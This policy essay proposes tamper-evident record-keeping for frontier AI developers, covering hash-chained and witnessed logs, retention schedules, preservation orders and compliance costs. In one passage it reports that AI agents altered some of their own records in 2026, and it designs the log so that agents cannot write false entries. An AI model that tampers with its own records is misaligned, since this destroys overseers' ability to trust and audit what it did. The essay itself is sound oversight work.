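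The examiner also needs to know that this month's log still contains everything in last month's. *Certificate Transparency Version 2.0* (Laurie, Messeri and Stradling) describes how to prove this for public logs of the certificates that websites use to prove their identity. In one example, a log grows from four entries to seven. The old tree becomes the left half of the new one, so a checker can calculate the new root from the old root and one hash covering the three new entries. If someone had changed any of the first four entries, the result would not match the log's new root. For a log with 1,048,576 entries, this kind of proof needs at most 21 hashes.

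Crosby and Wallach's design can also prove that a search result is complete. Each branch of the tree carries a summary of the entries below it, such as the largest transaction in a bank's log. A run register could store the maximum training compute for each branch. An examiner looking for runs above 10²⁴ FLOP could then skip every branch with a lower maximum and still be sure that the developer had not left any out of the results. However, she would be relying on the compute figures that staff entered.

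Speed should rarely be an obstacle. The 2009 prototype handled 1,750 events per second on one processor core, or about 150 million a day.

### Getting the root out of the developer's hands

The developer should regularly sign a summary that contains the root, the number of entries and the time, and send it outside the company. Because of the signature, the developer can't later deny having issued the summary. If an examiner finds two signed summaries with the same number of entries but different roots, she has proof that the company kept two versions of the log.

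A company could still sign a summary today and date it last March. *How to Time-Stamp a Digital Document* (Haber and Stornetta, 1991) addresses this problem with a digital version of the laboratory notebook. Scientists record their results in order on numbered, sewn-in pages, which makes it hard to insert a page later. In the digital version, a client sends a document's hash to a timestamping service, which adds the time and signs the result. The service doesn't need to see or keep the document.

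A client might persuade the time-stamping service to cheat, so each certificate also includes information from the one before it. The service can't back-date a document, because it has already issued the certificates that would have to refer to that document. It can't post-date one either, because the certificate would need information from requests that have not yet arrived. The remaining risk is that the service invents a chain of certificates long enough to exhaust anyone who tries to check it.

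Publishing the hashes makes it much harder to rewrite the chain undetected. Decentralized Thoughts' *The First Blockchain or How to Time-Stamp a Digital Document* (2020) reports that the company Surety has used the scheme since 1995 and prints its current hash in the New York Times. A forger would have to replace old newspapers in libraries around the world.

Haber and Stornetta also proposed a version with no central service. The document's hash selects a group of people from a public list, and each of them signs a timestamp for the document. If half the people on the list were willing to cheat and the hash selected 40 of them, a forger would have to try about 2⁴⁰, or a trillion, versions of the document to get a group made up entirely of cheaters. The scheme needs a long list of people who respond promptly, but a supervisor of frontier AI might find only a handful of suitable organisations.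 A timestamping service therefore seems more practical.

A timestamp shows that a document existed by a certain time, but not when someone wrote it or what other documents existed. Before a release, a company could write one memo in favour and one against, get timestamps for both, and later produce whichever suited it. The timestamping service would have received only their hashes. If staff had to enter both memos in a numbered log, the examiner could ask for the other one.

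The developer might also show the supervisor one version of the log and its auditor another, each internally consistent. Laurie and colleagues acknowledge that a dishonest log operator could do this to its users, but they leave the remedy outside their specification. Transparency.dev's *Can I Get a Witness Network* explains one remedy, which is to appoint outside organisations as witnesses. Each witness's computer stores the last root it saw. When the developer sends a new root, the witness requires proof that the new log extends the old one. *tlog cosignature*, a technical specification, sets out how the witness then countersigns the summary. The supervisor could refuse any root not signed by, say, three of five witnesses. Witnesses need to see only hashes, so the developer would not have to reveal its records to them.

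A similar system is already in use. *Auditing Key Transparency* (Galicer, Meunier and Lewi) describes how the internet company Cloudflare audits WhatsApp's directory of encryption keys, checking that each update is unique and in the right order. Filippo Valsorda, a cryptography engineer, points out that in newer logs the organisation that creates the entries often runs the log too, while Certificate Transparency separates these roles. A frontier developer would do both, so outside witnesses would be particularly important.

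Outsiders cannot detect changes to entries the developer added after the last witnessed root. With weekly roots, staff would have up to a week to rewrite a bad result. Hourly roots would take up less than 300 kilobytes a year, not counting signatures, so there is little reason to wait longer. A release approval should trigger a new root immediately.

Someone also has to audit the log. Crosby and Wallach note that if a log's operator knows nobody will audit a particular summary, it can safely tamper with the entries that summary covers. Auditors may select summaries at random, as long as each has some chance of selection. They will also need the old roots years later. Haber and Stornetta, in *Cryptographically Secure Digital Time-Stamping to Support Trust Management*, say that the security of their scheme depends on certain hash values remaining available. The supervisor and the witnesses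 should therefore each keep a copy of the roots.

A mismatched hash shows that a record changed, but it can't restore the original. The developer needs a separate backup for that.

### What exists for AI records

*Audit Trails for Accountability in Large Language Models* (Ojewale, Suresh and Venkatasubramanian, 2026) presents the most complete audit-trail design for AI, which has three layers. The first collects events from the software that trains, tests and runs models, along with decisions that people enter by hand. The second stores these records in order in a tamper-evident log. The third lets an auditor check the log and search it by model, dataset or deployment.

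The records of human decisions are the most useful part for a supervisor. Ordinary development tools already log settings and test scores, but Ojewale and colleagues note that these tools often leave out who approved a change and why. Their log has separate entries for approvals, for waivers of normal controls, and for formal statements, such as a declaration that an evaluation was complete. Each entry identifies the person responsible and includes the reasons, any conditions, and links to supporting documents. The log can also have rules, such as requiring an approval before every deployment, and software could then look for deployments without one.

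They built a small open-source version that records fine-tuning, evaluations, deployments and requests to a running model, and links the entries in a SHA-256 hash chain. An included program recalculates the chain and reports the first mismatch. They suggest that this kind of check can show that nobody has altered or cut short the log, but the version they built can't show this because it doesn't send its hashes to an outside party. A developer could rebuild the chain or delete the latest entries, and the program would still find no mismatch. The paper proposes signatures, outside timestamps and a shared ledger run by a neutral party, but the prototype has none of them.

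Developers can apply some of the same ideas to model weights by signing the model files. A program hashes every file in the model, and the developer signs the list of hashes. Anyone who receives the model can then check that the copy is complete and unchanged. But a developer could sign two different models under the same name, so each signature should have its own numbered entry in the log.

| Component | Status |
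|---|---|
| Linked timestamps with published hashes | In commercial use since 1995 |
| Merkle-tree logs | In use for website certificates |
| Outside auditor that checks the order of a log's updates | In use for WhatsApp's key directory |
| Signed model files | Tools exist |
| Hash-chained log of fine-tuning, approvals and deployment | Prototype by Ojewale and colleagues |
| Signed statements that link agents' sessions to code changes | Design in *Agentic process evidence* |
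| Signed entries, outside timestamps and a neutral ledger for AI logs | Proposed by Ojewale and colleagues |

The components that would stop a developer from rewriting its own log are well established elsewhere, but in this design for AI they are still proposals. Combining them would require little invention. It is less clear whether people would use the resulting logs well, and Ojewale and colleagues leave to future research the question of whether such logs change anyone's behaviour.

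### Unalterable storage or an audit trail

Rule 17a-4 of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) already gives brokerage firms in the United States two ways to protect electronic records. They can store records in a form that nobody can rewrite or erase, known as WORM ("write once, read many"), which the rule required until it was amended in 2022. They can now instead use a system with a complete audit trail, according to the SEC's *Amendments to Electronic Recordkeeping Requirements for Broker-Dealers* (2023). The trail must include every change and deletion, when it was made, who made it (if a person did), and anything else needed to recreate the original.

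The SEC explained in the Federal Register (2022) that many firms kept WORM copies only to satisfy the rule and worked in other systems, which were easier to search. Examiners usually took records from the working systems too, but would ask for the WORM copy if they suspected that someone had altered a record. So a WORM copy may be worth keeping even if almost nobody reads it, although the SEC concluded that a good audit trail could give the same protection.

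Trade associations had asked the SEC for a looser standard of "appropriate systems and controls". The SEC refused because it wanted a testable outcome, namely that a firm can produce the original of a record it has changed or deleted. AI legislation should require the same outcome. An examiner can test it by picking a changed entry and asking for the original. There is no such definite test for a promise to prevent "unintended alterations", as in the EU's Code of Practice.

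The SEC lets firms use both methods for different records, and a frontier developer should probably do the same.

| Record | Better method | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Raw evaluation outputs and agents' activity logs | Unalterable storage | They are complete when made, and nobody has a good reason to edit them |
| Approvals and objections | Unalterable storage | They are short, and people may want to rewrite them later; staff can add corrections as new entries |
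| Run register, lineage graph and list of safeguard changes | Audit trail | Staff add to them for months |
| Records with personal data | Audit trail | The developer may have to delete the data early |

The rule requires an audit trail only for final records, not drafts. A broker's running list of trades changes all day, for instance, but only the completed daily record needs a trail. If legislators copied this rule unchanged, an AI developer could argue that evaluation results are drafts until a manager approves the report, and discard the ones it disliked. The law should treat each result as final when the test run ends.

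Neither WORM storage nor an audit trail is safe from a dishonest administrator. The SEC accepts WORM storage that relies on software alone, which someone with full control of the computer may be able to switch off. Someone with similar control could edit an audit trail. Rule 17a-4 does not require outside witnesses, but adding them would let an examiner detect both kinds of tampering at very little cost.

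### Separating the log from what it describes

AI agents altered some of their own records in 2026, so a system being logged must not be able to write to the authoritative log, which is the version that the company and the supervisor treat as correct. It must not even be able to add new entries, because an agent could add false ones.

A separate recorder should write the log, on its own machine and with its own login accounts. It should take its information from systems the agent must go through to act, such as the training scheduler or the network gateway, and store the agent's own description of its actions in a separate, labelled file.

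The prototype by Ojewale and colleagues does not meet this standard. Its training logger runs as part of the training program and writes to an ordinary file, so anything that controls the program could probably also write to the log. That is reasonable for a demonstration, but a frontier developer would need to run the logger outside the training program.

The rule applies to people too. The head of product asked for the filter change in S-0207, so she should not administer the log that describes it. If AI agents help maintain the recorder's code, a person outside the team that uses those agents should approve each change.

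### How an examiner looks for gaps

She can start by checking the entry numbers for gaps. The recorder should number entries in sequence automatically, and if staff cancel an entry, its number should stay in the list with the reason for the cancellation. If the list goes from S-0208 to S-0210, she asks for S-0209. Numbering can't reveal an event that never reached the recorder. It also can't show whether a night without entries was uneventful or the recorder was off, so the recorder should add a routine entry every few minutes to show that it is running.

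Next, she compares the log with sources that its keepers do not control. For training runs, these include cloud bills and energy use. For evaluations, outside testers have their own copies of the results. For agents, a second system may have recorded the same messages, as one had in the investigation of the Hugging Face intrusion. Two systems run by different teams at the same company are better than one, but they are not fully independent.

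She should trace events in both directions, because each direction finds a different problem.

| Start from | Look for | Problem it can find |
|---|---|---|
| A filter setting on a live server | The safeguard entry for that setting | A change that nobody recorded |
| A safeguard entry | The server's settings on that date | An entry for a change that did not happen as described |
| A job on a cloud bill | The entry in the run register | An unregistered run |
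| An approval in the run register | The approver's messages, or an interview with her | An approval that nobody gave |

Examiners who only check that the log's entries are accurate will not find the missing ones. This mistake is easy to make because the log is usually the first thing the company hands over.

A record is also useless if nobody can find or open it. The examiner can test for this by asking for ten specific records without notice. Under the current text of Rule 17a-4 in the eCFR, the online edition of US federal regulations, brokerage firms must be ready at all times to provide stored records immediately, and must be able to supply them in both a human-readable form and a usable electronic format. A senior executive or an outside party must also sign an undertaking to provide the records, which gives the regulator a named person to call.

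For each of the ten records, the examiner notes how long it took to arrive, whether someone other than its author could find it, whether its hash matches the one in the log, and whether she can understand it. An encrypted file fails the test if nobody can find the key.

She can't check every record in this way, so she draws a random sample. The formula for spot-checking training segments applies here too. If 5% of the entries are defective, a sample of 59 has about a 95% chance of including at least one of them, and the sample she needs grows quickly as defects become rarer:

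| Share of entries that are defective | Sample for a 95% chance of finding at least one |
|---|---|
| 10% | 29 |
| 5% | 59 |
| 1% | 299 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 |

If all 59 entries are sound, she can be fairly confident that fewer than 5% of the log is defective. In a log of 100,000 entries, thousands could still be defective. If she finds one defect, the true rate could plausibly be as high as 8%, so she should find out what caused it and draw a larger sample.

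Random sampling is a poor way to find a single important falsehood. A company makes few major releases a year, so an examiner should check every release approval and sample the other records.

As in *SciCheck*, the examiner should draw a random sample only after the developer has committed to its records, here by sending a witnessed root. To look for missing records, she has to draw the sample from an independent list, such as the jobs on a cloud bill, and check for matching entries.

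### What a supervisor may infer from a missing record

A record may be missing because the law did not require it, staff forgot to make it, software failed, a routine schedule deleted it, or someone destroyed it. The log can help narrow down the cause. If the entry and its hash are still there but the file is gone, the record once existed. If there is no entry but the cloud bill shows a large job, staff probably never registered the run.

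Whether a missing test result was likely to be unfavourable depends on whether unfavourable results go missing more often than others. Suppose 20% of a company's dangerous-capability tests have unfavourable results. If staff lose 1% of all results by accident, a missing one has a 20% chance of being unfavourable, the same as any other. But if 10% of unfavourable results and 1% of favourable ones go missing, the chance is

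(0.2 × 0.10) ÷ (0.2 × 0.10 + 0.8 × 0.01) ≈ 71%.

The examiner usually won't know these rates, but she can use outside copies to help estimate them. Suppose outside testers kept the results of 50 tests, ten of them unfavourable, and the company has lost its own copies of six, five of them unfavourable. If the losses were random, five or more of the six would be unfavourable only about once in 1,500 times. She would have good reason to suspect that someone chose which files to remove.

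A supervisor can sometimes act on a missing record without guessing what it contained. The SEC notes that a firm breaks the SEC's rules if it can't produce a required record because someone overwrote or lost it. An AI law could likewise make the loss itself a breach, and let the supervisor treat a step as not taken if the developer can't show that it was. A release with no record of approval would count as unapproved, and a developer without the results of a required test would have to run the test again. These consequences are fair even for an honest mistake, because the developer controlled the records.

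The supervisor should need further evidence before presuming that the contents were damning, such as a pattern of selective losses or signs that someone destroyed files on purpose. Similarly, Rule 37(e) of the US Federal Rules of Civil Procedure lets a court presume that lost electronic information was unfavourable only if the party that lost it intended to deprive the other side of it.

Penalties should also be lower for a company that finds a gap itself, logs it promptly and explains what happened. If admitting a gap brought the same penalty as being caught with one, staff would be tempted to fill it with an invented record, which is harder for an examiner to detect than a missing one.

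## Setting how long each record is kept

A developer can lawfully delete a record once its retention period has ended. Drafters choose how long that period lasts and which event starts it, and the choice of event can matter more than the length.

The table compares a fixed term of ten years from release with a term that ends five years after the developer withdraws the model.

| Time on the market | Ten years from release | Five years after withdrawal |
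|---|---|---|
| 1 year | Year 10 | Year 6 |
| 5 years | Year 10 | Year 10 |
| 8 years | Year 10 | Year 13 |
| 12 years | Year 10, while the model is still on sale | Year 17 |

A fixed term has a definite end date, and software can apply it automatically. But a model can cause harm on its last day of use, when a fixed term may already have expired. A term that starts when the model is withdrawn avoids this, although someone then has to establish when use ended. The product name doesn't reliably show this, since DeepSeek kept one name while it replaced the underlying model. The term should therefore run separately for each set of weights, identified by its hash.

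### The periods in current laws and proposals

| Text | Records | Period | What starts the clock |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU Code, Transparency chapter | Earlier versions of the model documentation | 10 years | Placing the model on the market |
| EU Code, Safety and Security chapter | Descriptions of the model, evaluations and mitigations | At least 10 years | Placing the model on the market |
| EU Code, Safety and Security chapter | Key risk decisions | None stated | None stated |
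| EU Code, Safety and Security chapter | Information on serious incidents | At least 5 years | The incident or the document, whichever is later |
| California SB 53 and the amended RAISE Act | Text cut from published documents | 5 years | None stated |
| SB 1047 (vetoed) | Safety protocol, test records and audit reports | 5 years | End of commercial or public availability |
| SB 1047 (vetoed) | Employees' internal disclosures and the replies | At least 7 years | Creation of each document |
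| First RAISE text (replaced) | Safety protocol and test records | 5 years | End of deployment |

Under the ten-year rule in the European Union's *General Purpose AI Code of Practice, Transparency Chapter* (2025), the duty to keep each version of a model's documentation ends ten years after the model reached the market, no matter when staff wrote that version. The odd result is that if staff replace a version in year nine, they need to keep the old one for only one more year.

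The *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025) sets no retention period for records of key risk decisions, which an examiner would find hardest to replace. The summary by artificialintelligenceact.eu is misleading here, because it describes a ten-year minimum for risk management records in general. The Code's rule for incident records is better. If a company discovers and documents a January incident in August, the five-year retention period starts in August.

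The California Legislature's *California Senate Bill 53* (2025) and the New York State Assembly's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* both require developers to keep redacted text for five years, but neither sets a start date. The five years could run from when staff wrote the text, published the redacted document, or replaced it. Counting from replacement would be the most useful, since a framework may stay in force for years, but a company could reasonably choose an earlier date. New York's amended Act also does not include failure to keep this text among the breaches that can bring a civil penalty. Under the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025), the first RAISE text, a developer that broke its retention duties could have faced a penalty of up to $10 million for a first violation.

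Retention periods in other industries vary widely. SEC Rule 17a-4 requires US brokerage firms to keep their main ledgers for six years and most business communications for three. Article 58 of the EU's Clinical Trials Regulation requires sponsors to keep a trial's master file for at least 25 years after the trial ends. The International Atomic Energy Agency's standard safeguards agreement, INFCIRC/153, sets a minimum of five years for nuclear material records. Clinical trial records are probably kept longer than nuclear ones because a medicine's side effects can take decades to appear, while inspectors check nuclear accounts regularly and so rarely need very old ones.

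### Working out a standard term

In the AI cases known so far, companies discovered problems within months. Anthropic took about seven months to find the January 2026 intrusion in its evaluation transcripts, and about eleven to notice that contractors were exempt from its filters. But these are only the problems that someone found, and frontier models are too new for anyone to have seen a harm emerge after ten years.

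Under a general US statute, 28 U.S.C. § 2462, the federal government usually has five years from a violation to sue for a civil penalty. If a developer broke the law on a model's last day of use, a retention period of five years from that day would end just as the time to sue ran out. Keeping records for a sixth year would leave some margin for a lawsuit filed near the deadline. The EU's 2024 Product Liability Directive, which covers software, generally lets injured people claim for up to ten years after a product reaches the market, and up to 25 if the injury was slow to appear.

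A reasonable standard term would be to keep each record until **ten years after the model's first use or six years after its last use, whichever is later**. First use means the first time anyone, inside or outside the company, uses the model for something other than training or testing it. Last use includes generating training data for another model. The ten-year minimum should add little work for companies that signed the EU Code, because they already keep much of their documentation that long.

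The term also has to allow for a model's descendants. In the lineage example, the company sells C, a compressed version of B, and E, a smaller model trained on B's answers. Suppose C is on sale from August 2026 to August 2029, and E stays on sale until August 2033. If E harms someone that summer, officials may need B's test results to find out where the behaviour came from. The term for B's records should therefore start when E's use ends, which would keep them until August 2039. A term of ten years from C's release would end in August 2036.

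This extension should cover only models made directly from the one in question. If it covered all descendants, a company that trained each generation on the previous one's answers might never be able to delete its records.

### Open weights and internal models

Once a developer publishes a model's weights, anyone can keep a copy, so use may never end. The California Legislature's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (2024), or SB 1047, would have required developers to keep records for as long as the model "is made available" plus five years, but did not specify by whom. If copies on other people's websites counted, a developer might have had to keep its records forever. It could have taken its own copy down after a week and deleted the records five years later if only that copy counted.

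For open weights, the law should treat the day the developer stops distributing the model as its last day of use. The ten-year minimum then prevents the developer from shortening the term much by withdrawing the model quickly. The supervisor should also be able to extend the term by five years at a time while the model remains in wide use.

A retention period that starts at release never begins for a model that a company uses only internally. The EU Code's ten-year periods have this defect. The amended RAISE Act defines deployment as making a model available to a third party, so a company needs no release report for a purely internal model and has no redacted report to keep.

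The first RAISE text handled internal models much better because its definition of deployment included the developer's own use, except for training or developing the model itself, evaluating models, and complying with the law. Under a literal reading, a company that used one model to write the training code for its successor would have deployed the first model. SB 1047 was less clear because it required developers to record their tests before using a model internally for most purposes, but based the retention period on commercial or public availability.

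The standard term starts with first use, so it covers internal models without a special rule. But staff abandon some models after training, before first use. The developer should keep an abandoned model's test records for six years after the closing entry in the run register or until it deletes the weights, whichever is later. Otherwise, someone could revive the model after the evidence of why staff abandoned it was gone.

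### A retention schedule

The schedule below uses the standard term for records that explain important decisions, and shorter periods for bulky or personal material.

| Record | How long to keep it | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Hashes, lineage graph, run register, automatic list of safeguard changes, and witnessed roots | Permanently | They are small, and later records refer to them |
| Every version of the safety framework and its thresholds | Permanently | Old test results make little sense without the threshold that applied |
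| Forecasts, approvals, objections and full safeguard entries | Standard term | Nobody can reconstruct them |
| Evaluations behind a decision, including raw outputs | Standard term | An examiner may need to grade the answers again |
| Other evaluation outputs | 3 years after the test | Three annual audits can examine them |
| Weights of released models, versions behind a decision, parents and teachers | Standard term | Officials may need to test them after a late incident |
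| Other selected checkpoints | 2 years after first use | They help trace new behaviour, which users are most likely to notice early |
| Full checkpoints for re-running training | 1 year after the run | Suitable chips and software become harder to find |
| Logs behind compute totals | 6 years after the model's last training run | This covers the usual five years for a federal penalty, plus a year |
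| Incident files and staff complaints about safety | 6 years after the final report or reply, or the standard term if later | Investigations can continue long after the event |
| AI agents' activity logs, and staff messages about releases and safeguards | 18 months | This exceeds the eleven months that the contractor exemption went unnoticed |
| Customer conversations that a safeguard flagged | 18 months | Misuse may become clear only when someone compares several cases |
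| Other customer conversations | No minimum | They contain a great deal of personal information, and few bear on safety |

These terms are judgements, and supervisors should revise them as they learn how long problems take to surface. The 18-month term for activity logs is the least well supported because it rests on so few cases. It is still safer than a 90-day term, under which the evidence of the January intrusion would have been deleted before Anthropic looked for it.

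The number of stored checkpoints falls over time. A company might start with around 20 copies of a model's weights and keep perhaps half after two years. When the standard term ends, it deletes the rest and keeps only the hashes.

Employees' names should not stay in permanent records indefinitely. When the standard term ends, the company can delete the names and leave the job titles. If the company closes, its permanent records should pass to the supervisor.

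The company should log each scheduled deletion, with the date and the rule that allowed it. An examiner who later finds a file missing can then tell whether the company deleted it on schedule or lost it.

### Freezing records during an investigation

A preservation order tells a company to stop deleting certain records, usually before anyone has asked to read them. On 8 January 2026 the European Commission ordered X, the social media platform, to keep all internal documents and data relating to Grok until the end of the year. The order extended an earlier one about the platform's algorithms. The Commission opened formal proceedings over Grok later that month.

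An authority can issue such an order early because the company only has to keep what it already has. But the order cannot recover anything the company has deleted or never recorded. If nobody logged which version of Grok produced the sexualised images, keeping every document until December might not reveal it.

A developer should therefore have to stop deleting relevant records as soon as it learns of a serious incident, without waiting for an order. The freeze should cover the models involved, the safeguards around them, and the logs from at least a month before the first sign of trouble. If the supervisor later issues an order, it should specify:

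- which records and dates it covers
- where the developer must store them, and who may open them
- whether an examiner may run any preserved model
- when the order ends, and who can renew it.

The Grok order has a fixed end date, so the company doesn't have to keep everything indefinitely, but an investigation may continue past that date. Reviewing an order every six months would make it less likely to lapse by accident or to continue after it is no longer needed.

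### The dispute over ChatGPT logs

Preserving records can conflict with a promise or legal duty to delete them. The New York Times sued OpenAI for copyright infringement in December 2023. More than 16 months later, a magistrate judge ordered the company to "preserve and segregate all output log data" that it would otherwise delete, even if a user had asked for the deletion or a privacy law required it (Wang, 2025, *In re OpenAI Inc. Copyright Infringement Litig*).

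OpenAI asked the court to reconsider, but Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Fails To Pare Back Order To Preserve User Data* (2025) reports that District Judge Sidney Stein upheld the order in June. Stein considered it a "permissible inference" that some users would delete conversations because they were using ChatGPT to infringe copyright. If so, the surviving conversations would understate the infringement. That concern is reasonable, but people also delete conversations about their health, work and families, and the order covered those too.

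A random sample could have tested the inference with far less intrusion. Suppose one deleted conversation in 10,000 reproduced a news article. A sample of a million would contain about 100 such conversations, give or take 20, which is precise enough to compare with the conversations users kept. The sample would not include every infringing conversation, so it would be less useful to a publisher trying to prove each copy. The court did use sampling for disclosure. In November 2025 Wang ordered OpenAI to hand over 20 million conversations with identifying details removed, and Stein upheld that order in January 2026.

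The U.S. District Court for the Southern District of New York's *Stipulation and Order to Terminate OpenAI's Ongoing Obligations Under the Preservation Order* (2025) released OpenAI from the broad preservation duty as of 26 September 2025, after about four and a half months. OpenAI still had to keep the data it had already set aside. MLex's *OpenAI freed from US chat-preservation order in discovery deal with news outlets* (2025) reported that this requirement excluded data from the European Economic Area, Switzerland and the UK, and that OpenAI also had to continue preserving the outputs of certain agreed accounts. OpenAI's *How we're responding to The New York Times' data demands* (2025) said that the newspaper was still demanding that the company keep a set of user data from April to September.

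In July 2026 the news organisations asked the court to penalise OpenAI. Law360's *OpenAI Accused Of Hiding Evidence In NYT Copyright Fight* reports that they accused the company of deleting conversation logs and of concealing for two years that it had tools to search its training data and ChatGPT's outputs for their articles. OpenAI called the allegations "blatantly false", according to World IP Review's *NYT accuses OpenAI of lying and destroying evidence*. In early November, the publishers were still waiting for a ruling on whether they could win without a full trial, according to *OpenAI quotes 20 briefs, US government included, against New York Times* (Rijo, 2026).

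The dispute might have been narrower if the parties had agreed on a sample and a set of accounts at the start. A record-keeping law can settle some of these questions in advance. It should let a freeze override a user's deletion request only for conversations connected to the incident, and require the developer to store those conversations apart from its ordinary data and not use them for anything else.

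### Deleting personal data without breaking the log

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people the right to have their personal data erased in many circumstances. Article 17 makes exceptions where EU or member-state law requires a company to keep the data, and where someone needs the data for a legal claim. A retention duty in a Californian statute would not qualify for the first exception. The EU's own Code of Practice probably wouldn't either, because companies sign it voluntarily. The Code's incident rule applies "without prejudice" to other EU law, so it isn't meant to override the GDPR. If European legislators want developers to keep personal data for an examiner, they should put the duty and its time limit in binding law.

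Deletion also seems to conflict with tamper-evident logs, since removing an entry breaks the chain. Developers can avoid this by keeping personal data out of the chain:

1. The software stores the personal data and a long random number in a separate encrypted file, and puts only their joint hash in the log, as for hazardous test content.
2. When the company has to delete the data, the software destroys the file, the number and the encryption key.
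3. It adds a log entry with the date and the legal reason for the deletion.

The old hash stays in place, so the chain still verifies, but the hash reveals nothing without the random number. Destroying every copy of the key also makes any encrypted backups unreadable.

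## Deciding how much recording is reasonable

A duty can require the right records and still cost more than it is worth. To judge this, a drafter needs to know the added cost, which is what a developer would spend on records under the duty minus what it already spends on records for its own engineers. The table divides the burden into six parts.

| Part of the burden | What developers already do | What a duty would add |
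|---|---|---|
| Capturing data | Schedulers, testing tools and servers log jobs, scores and settings | Reasons, approvals and objections, and a recorder that the logged systems can't write to |
| Storing it | Keep recent logs, and checkpoints they may need to resume a run | Longer terms, encryption and a second copy |
| Organising it for outsiders | Each team uses its own names and folders | An index, one name per model, and a key to abbreviations |
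| Staff time | Engineers maintain tools for their own use | People to run the registers, look for gaps and answer examiners |
| Slower research | Managers approve the largest runs | Entries before smaller runs and tests, and waits for an approver |
| Legal and security exposure | Lawyers and security staff protect what the company keeps | More documents for opponents to demand and thieves to copy |

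Developers already pay to capture and store much of the information, because engineers can't repair a failed run without logs. McKernon and colleagues wanted their proposed registry to consist mainly of information companies already have. A recording duty can also rely mainly on existing information, except for reasons and objections. The work of organising the files is easy to forget when estimating costs, because nobody inside the company needs it done.

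### An illustrative budget

Suppose a developer hires 12 people for the duty, at $400,000 each including benefits. Four run the recorder and the registers, three keep the evaluation and safeguard records, two manage stored models, two index files and answer examiners, and one deals with privacy and legal questions. The company spends $3.4 million on storage, enough for 1,000 full checkpoints of a model with 10¹² parameters, and $0.5 million on five outside witnesses. The yearly total is

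12 × $400,000 + $3.4 million + $0.5 million = $8.7 million.

The FRONTIER Act's large tier starts at $1 billion of AI development spending over three years, or about $333 million a year. For a company at that floor, the duty would cost 2.6% of that annual spending. For a company at the very large tier's floor of $10 billion over three years, it would cost 0.26%.

All the inputs are guesses, so the next table changes them one at a time.

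| Assumption | In the budget | Alternative | Total per year | Share at the large tier's floor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dedicated staff | 12 | 6 | $6.3 million | 1.9% |
| Dedicated staff | 12 | 30 | $15.9 million | 4.8% |
| Storage | 1,000 full checkpoints | 20 copies of the weights, and 60 segments for re-running | $5.5 million | 1.7% |
| Storage | 1,000 full checkpoints | The same for each of three models | $15.5 million | 4.7% |
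| Witnesses | $0.5 million | $1 million | $9.2 million | 2.8% |
| Everyone else's time | None | One hour a week from 1,000 researchers and engineers | $18.3 million | 5.5% |

The most important assumption is that the duty takes no time from anyone outside the team. If 1,000 people outside it each spent an hour a week on the duty, for 48 weeks at $200 an hour, that would cost $9.6 million, more than everything else in the budget. Delays could cost as much. At $2 per chip-hour, a company with 100,000 chips pays $4.8 million a day for them, so two idle days a year would also cost more than the whole budget. In practice, the chips would usually run other jobs while one waited for approval.

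A drafter of record-keeping rules can save staff more time by making entries quick to complete than by cutting the number of files. If the scheduler fills in nine fields of a run's entry and the engineer types two sentences about the run's purpose, the entry takes a couple of minutes. If the engineer has to copy the same settings into three forms, staff will resent the duty and fill in the forms badly.

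A company that only just qualifies for the large tier would probably also need a smaller team. With six staff, the cheaper storage and $100,000 for witnesses, it would spend about $2.7 million, or 0.8% of its development spending.

The budget leaves out the costs of lawsuits, thefts and the examiner's work. Reading the records can be a large part of the examiner's costs, judging by the $400,000 of AI usage in the Hugging Face investigation.

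### What official estimates and experience suggest

In September 2024 the US Commerce Department proposed that companies tell it each quarter about any large training runs and computing clusters they planned for the next six months (Federal Register, 2024). The proposal covered training runs above 10²⁶ operations and clusters with a peak speed above 10²⁰ operations per second. After each report, companies would have 30 days to answer detailed questions about subjects such as security, ownership of the weights and red-team results.

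The department estimated that this would take all new respondents a combined 5,000 hours a year, and thought that between zero and 15 companies were above the thresholds. If there were 15, each would spend about 333 hours a year, or two months of one person's work, which would cost about $67,000 at $200 an hour. The 12 people in the budget work about 24,000 hours a year, which is 72 times those 333 hours.

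Much of the difference comes from what each figure covers. The department counted the time needed to answer a survey, while the team in the budget creates and maintains the records behind those answers. The Defense Production Act, on which the department relied, also lets the president require companies to keep records, but the proposal asked only for reports. The estimate may have been too low even for reporting. The questions could cover anything relevant to safety or national security, and the notice doesn't show how the department arrived at 5,000 hours.

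CCIA (2024), a trade association for technology companies, objected that quarterly reports would burden the companies and the officials who had to read them. It asked for reports once or twice a year and 60 days to answer questions. Nobody found out whether CCIA was right about the burden. The reporting proposal implemented Executive Order 14110, which the Trump administration rescinded (Paul Hastings, *White House Releases AI Action Plan*), and FR Tracker's *Docket No. 240905-0231* lists no final rule.

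Securities regulation shows how expensive record-keeping can become. The Consolidated Audit Trail is a central database that tracks orders for shares and options across US markets. Its projected yearly costs rose above $248 million before savings brought the 2025 forecast down to about $196 million, according to InvestmentNews' *SEC moves to cut costs for Consolidated Audit Trail after court setback*. The SEC's chairman, Paul Atkins, said the costs had "ballooned beyond belief."

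The exchanges and associations that ran the database controlled its budget, but a 2023 SEC order let them pass all of their costs on to their members, mostly brokers. A federal appeals court struck the order down in July 2025. According to National Law Review's *Court Sends SEC Back to the Drawing Board* (2025), it did so because the exchanges could pass on the costs while keeping control of the spending, and because the SEC had relied on an outdated economic analysis. InvestmentNews' *Court strikes down SEC CAT funding plan, puts broker-dealer costs under fire* reports that the judges criticised the SEC for using cost estimates from 2016 when actual costs were much higher.

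The SEC then approved a two-year arrangement that splits the cost of each trade equally between the exchange, the buyer's broker and the seller's broker (FindKnowDo, *SEC Adopts Two-Year Interim CAT Funding Model*). The industry went back to court, and in May 2026 SIFMA, a second trade group, backed the new challenge (*Motion for Leave to File Brief of Amicus Curiae*, 2026). On 20 November the SEC proposed to take over the database itself, fund it with money from Congress, and cut its yearly costs by more than $100 million (Randall, *SEC proposes overhaul of Consolidated Audit Trail to cut costs*, 2026). Comments are due by 25 January 2027 (Legis1, *SEC Proposes Taking Control of Trade Data*, 2026).

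The comparison with AI is loose, because CAT collects and processes an entire market's data in one system. A duty that leaves records with each developer avoids most of that expense. Still, the dispute suggests that the supervisor should recalculate the cost of the duty every two years from what developers actually spend, and that whoever sets the fees of witnesses and verifiers should have to pay part of them.

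CAT also shows how much retention periods can affect costs at scale. Its operators proposed keeping some data for a shorter time, with estimated savings of $23.5–32 million, according to Katten's *A Leaner CAT for 2026*. They argued that this would not make it harder to oversee the markets.

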